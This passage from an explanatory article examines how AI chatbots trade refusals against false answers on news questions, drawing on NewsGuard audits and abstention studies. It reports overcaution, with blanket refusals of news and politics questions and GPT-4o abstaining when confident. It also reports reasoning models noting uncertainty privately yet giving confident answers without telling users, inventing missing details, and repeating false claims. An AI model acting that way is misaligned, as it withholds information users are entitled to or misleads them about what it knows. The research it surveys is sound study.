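The share of all responses that repeated a false claim nearly doubled, but the chatbots also answered more questions. The risk that an answer was false rose by only about a third, from 26% to 35%. The share of debunkings also rose, by 14 percentage points.

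Refusals fell by 31 percentage points, while false answers rose by 17. If nothing else had changed, about 55% of the additional answers would have been false (17 ÷ 31), roughly twice the rate among questions chatbots already answered in 2024. This suggests that the chatbots had been at least somewhat more likely to refuse questions they would have answered falsely. But both the claims and the chatbots changed between the audits, so the 55% is only a rough guide.

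### How NewsGuard counted refusals

NewsGuard counted refusals as failures in August 2024, and still did so in its July 2025 audit, published two weeks before its report on August 2025. By this measure, the chatbots' fail rate fell from 49% to 35% over the year. NewsGuard (2025) nevertheless announced in a subheading that the "average fail rate doubles", leaving refusals out of the 2024 figure. Further down, it acknowledged that the fail rate including refusals had fallen, and attributed the higher 2024 figure to the chatbots' caution.

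Both comparisons are arithmetically correct, but counting refusals as failures rewards a chatbot for guessing whenever it has any chance of being right, and leaving them out lets it get a perfect score by refusing everything. Reporting coverage (the share of questions answered) together with selective risk (the error rate on those answers) avoids both problems.

The choice of month matters even more. In NewsGuard's first audit, in July 2024, 90 of 300 responses contained false claims. The chatbots did much worse in December, according to NewsGuard's *December 2024 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025).

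| Audit | False | Refused | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 30% | 29% | 71% | 42% |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 69% | 26% |
| December 2024 | 40% | 22% | 78% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 88% | 32% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 95% | 21% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 100% | 35% |

Comparing the two Julys gives the opposite of the headline result. The share of false responses fell by a third, and selective risk halved even though coverage rose from 71% to 95%. The results probably vary so much because each audit uses only ten claims. Each claim accounts for a tenth of the responses, so one that every chatbot gets wrong can raise the false rate by ten points. NewsGuard suggested that the July 2025 results were good partly because there was less breaking news. The long decline in refusals is much clearer than any trend in errors.

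Results for individual chatbots rest on about 30 responses each. Claude's false rate of 10% in August 2025 represents three responses, the same as a year earlier, and Axios reports that Gemini's rate rose from 7% to 17%, or from two responses to five. Perplexity changed most. The Decoder reports that it debunked every claim in August 2024 but repeated almost half of them a year later. NewsGuard attributes the overall increase to a "structural tradeoff", in which chatbots gained web search and stopped declining questions. That explanation doesn't fit Perplexity well, because it was already a search service in 2024 and declined nothing in that year's audit.

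Prompts written to produce misinformation also raise the false rate. In the voice assistant test, ChatGPT Voice and Gemini Live repeated false claims in response to about half of these prompts, but only about one in ten of the others. NewsGuard defends the prompts as "a feature, not a bug" because some real users try to generate propaganda. They are a fair test of guardrails, but writing a false script on request doesn't show that a chatbot is mistaken about the news, so the 35% doesn't estimate how often an ordinary reader gets a false answer.

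NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the results. It sells its data to AI companies as guardrails and offers them custom tests, so a finding that chatbots can't recognise false claims on their own helps it sell its database of false claims. It also describes a chatbot that doesn't respond to questions about the news as "an incomplete product". This interest doesn't make its counts wrong, and NewsGuard offers prompts and examples to outside researchers on request.

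NewsGuard reported a rate of more than 28% for 11 chatbots in January 2026, which is lower than the August 2025 rate but well within the earlier swings. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — May 2026* (2026) tested the same 11 services on ten more claims, but its public summary gives no overall rate. Neither summary gives the share of refusals, which is needed to calculate selective risk.

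### A score that rewards "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, blame test scoring for much of the guessing. Most tests of language models, including nine of the ten popular ones the researchers examined, give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of guessing correctly therefore averages 0.2 points by guessing and zero by abstaining. Developers who train and select models for high scores thus encourage them to guess. NewsGuard's original fail rate, which treated refusals and false claims alike, created the same incentive.

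Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold, *t*, in the instructions for each question and to penalise errors accordingly:

- a correct answer earns 1 point
- "I don't know" earns 0
- a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points

If the model's answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. For a threshold of 0.75, an error costs 0.75 ÷ 0.25, or 3 points. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for this case, but its own formula gives 3.)

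| Chance that the answer is right | Expected score at *t* = 0.75 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 − 0.40 × 3 = −0.60 | Abstain |
| 75% | 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 | Either |
| 80% | 0.80 − 0.20 × 3 = +0.20 | Answer |
| 95% | 0.95 − 0.05 × 3 = +0.80 | Answer |

The same rule can be used to compare NewsGuard's results from the two Augusts, if a debunking counts as a correct answer. The scores below are per 100 responses.

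| Cost of a false answer | Threshold | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0 | 51 | 65 |
| 1 point | 0.5 | 33 | 30 |
| 3 points | 0.75 | −3 | −40 |
| 9 points | 0.9 | −111 | −250 |

The chatbots of August 2025 did better than those of 2024 only if a false answer does less than about 0.82 times as much harm as a correct one does good. A reader who thinks a false news report does several times as much harm as a correct one does good should therefore prefer the more cautious chatbots of 2024, even though they debunked fewer claims. At a threshold of 0.75, a chatbot that refused every question would have scored higher than the average chatbot in both years.

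Kalai and colleagues concede that the right penalty depends on the subject and the user, and that any fixed threshold is somewhat arbitrary. They argue that stating a threshold is still useful because a single model can then do well at every threshold. If the penalty isn't stated, the model has no basis for balancing errors against refusals.

### Whether models follow the threshold

A model can abstain often without weighing its chance of being right. Moon (2026) tested this in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* with 12 versions of four small open models. The main questions were 1,000 short factual ones, all with answers. Moon used an equivalent form of the scoring rule, in which abstaining earns *t* and a wrong answer earns nothing.

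At a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a one-line instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, the higher threshold made the models abstain slightly less often, although the rule requires them to abstain more often.

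Some decisions were also inconsistent. A model that declines a question when it needs to be 50% confident shouldn't answer it when it needs to be 90% confident, but one model made this kind of error on 40% of the questions. Moon then told the models the probability that a proposed answer was correct, so they didn't have to judge their own confidence. The required confidence still barely affected whether they gave the answer.

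Larger models do better. Moon reports that in a case study by Kalai's team, four leading models abstained more as the confidence threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four still scored below a model that always abstained. So the threshold rule is a sound way to score answers, but stating it in a prompt is not enough to make a model follow it. A newsroom that adds "say if you are unsure" to its instructions may see many more refusals without the model becoming better at judging which questions to refuse.

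### Questions with no good answer

In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues at Meta (2025) tested 20 models on a wider range of reasons to abstain. They combined 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions left out necessary details, such as the weight of a dog that needed medicine. Others assumed something false, had no known answer or depended on opinion. One group, which the researchers called "stale", concerned facts that had changed since the models' training data ended.

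Stale questions, whose answers may have changed, are the closest to breaking news. A model without web search can't know the new answer, but it can say that its information may be out of date. Among the models tested on these questions, those that answered more of the answerable ones correctly tended to abstain less on the unanswerable ones, so getting better at answering evidently didn't make a model more cautious.

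The models abstained almost perfectly on a set of well-known unknowns but almost never on a set of medical cases with missing details. Model size made little difference. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well on average.

Training models to reason step by step made them worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were made from and found that abstention fell by 24% on average. It fell even on mathematics and science questions, which such training focuses on. When the researchers let the models reason for longer, accuracy rose, but abstention stayed the same or got worse. The models sometimes invented missing details and then solved the completed problem, much as ChatGPT made up reasons for the user's "confusion" about Maduro.

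The models often wrote in their reasoning that something was uncertain, then gave a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models showed internal signs of recognising that a problem had no solution but failed to tell the user.

Software that held back answers whenever a model's reasoning contained doubts would produce false alarms, like a newsroom rule that holds too many ordinary stories. When Kirichenko and colleagues included the reasoning in their assessment, they found more expressions of uncertainty, but many accompanied questions that the model could answer. This was especially so with a model trained to keep questioning itself.

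A set of instructions on when to abstain raised the abstention rate without causing many unnecessary refusals. This looks better than Moon's result, but Moon's questions all had answers. Instructions may help a model notice that a question lacks a necessary detail without helping it judge whether its own answer is right, and news questions require both abilities.

The results have limits. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025. Current models may do better, though in the Stanford test of February 2026, newer chatbots with web search still accepted many false premises. The finding about reasoning comes mainly from two open models, and results were mixed when the researchers varied how long OpenAI's o1 reasoned. Another language model classified each response as an abstention or not, and its labels matched human labels 88% of the time.

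### Confidence on unfamiliar questions

Developers can have a separate program, rather than the model that writes the answer, decide whether to withhold it. The program estimates the probability that the answer is right and shows the answer only if that probability is above a threshold. This resembles a newsroom's rule for holding drafts, and it is easier to inspect and adjust than the model's own behavior.

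Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared two such filters for Qwen3-14B, an open model. The simpler filter prompted Qwen to judge whether its own answer was true, then turned the reply into a probability using a conversion based on 500 questions with known answers. The other, a "selector", was a copy of Qwen trained on 8,000 examples of right and wrong answers. They tested both filters on 2,000 new general knowledge questions from the TriviaQA dataset, at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85.

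| Per 100 TriviaQA questions | Simple filter | Trained selector |
|---|---|---|
| Answers shown (coverage) | 20.2 | 30.9 |
| Right answers shown | 15.6 | 26.4 |
| Wrong answers shown | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| Selective risk | 23.0% | 14.5% |

The selector let through almost 11 more correct answers per 100 questions without letting through more wrong ones. Terven and colleagues also tried training the answering model itself to abstain, using rewards based on the threshold, but found no consistent improvement.

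The researchers then applied both filters, without adjusting either one, to NQ-Open, a set of real search queries. The selector again did better than the simple filter, but it scored worse than refusing every question would have. A program marked the answers by exact wording, so some answers marked wrong may have been right, although a partial check by people supported the TriviaQA result.

Moon had the same problem. A filter that Moon tuned on the test questions clearly beat the "I abstain" instruction at a threshold of 0.5. When Moon tuned the filter on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, whose questions range from famous subjects to obscure ones, it did worse than the instruction at 0.75. Moon also trained one model to follow two stated thresholds. The model did not follow other thresholds consistently, and it stopped abstaining when Moon added a single line to the prompt.

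Both studies set a filter on one group of trivia questions and tested it only on another. A sudden political event differs far more from the questions that developers use to set a filter. Setting the filter on last month's news would probably help with routine news, but that news would contain few events like the capture of a president. The estimated probability would therefore be least reliable for such events, when it is most needed. Kalai and colleagues likewise list questions that differ from the training data as a cause of errors. A fixed rule such as "search before denying that an event happened" doesn't depend on that estimate, which is a reason to use one alongside a filter.

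### The cost of refusing too often

Models can also be much too cautious. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), researchers told GPT-4o to abstain if its confidence was below a stated threshold. When its measured confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46%, though it should always have answered because its confidence was above the threshold. Moon reports from the same research that GPT-4o declined 47% of questions even at a threshold of 10%.

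The models in Moon's study lost many right answers this way. When Moon told them never to abstain, they answered between 35% and 61% of questions correctly. With the "I abstain" line they attempted only about 9%, so on average they must have withheld right answers to at least a quarter of the questions.

In 2024, chatbots refused questions about the news partly because, as Axios reports, companies had trained most of them to decline most questions about news and politics. Such refusals depend on the subject, not on whether the model knows the answer, so they block true reports as well as false ones. NewsGuard's complaint about "incomplete" products has some merit, because a person who asks about a false rumour learns more from a debunking than from a refusal.

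A refusal also leaves the checking to a user who may not be able to do it. When a newsroom holds a draft, an editor can read the press release or call the company, but a chatbot's user may have asked because they had no better source. Stanford HAI cites a survey in which about a third of American adults who get news from chatbots said they struggled to tell what was true. Referring these users elsewhere helps only if the chatbot tells them where to look.

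An answer with a warning falls between answering and refusing, and researchers disagree about how to count it. Kirichenko and colleagues treat a response that expresses uncertainty or adds caveats as an abstention, while NewsGuard counts a false claim with a caveat as misinformation. Meta AI's answer about Ukrainian soldiers in France, which put its doubts in the sixth paragraph, could therefore count as an abstention under the first rule and misinformation under the second. When the warning comes that late, NewsGuard's rule is closer to the reader's experience. A warning in the first sentence is much more like an editor's note on a draft held from publication.

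A chatbot's refusal to answer does less harm when the user can easily check a reliable source. In October 2026, Claude gave registration deadlines for a congressional district in Michigan that were later than the real ones, according to Bot Mutiny. A voter who relied on those dates could have lost the chance to vote, and a link to the election office would have let them check the deadline in a minute. In the first hours after Maduro's capture, there was no comparable official page to confirm it, and a bare refusal would have left people with whatever was circulating on social media. A chatbot could still have told them which news organisations were reporting the capture and whether any had confirmed it independently.
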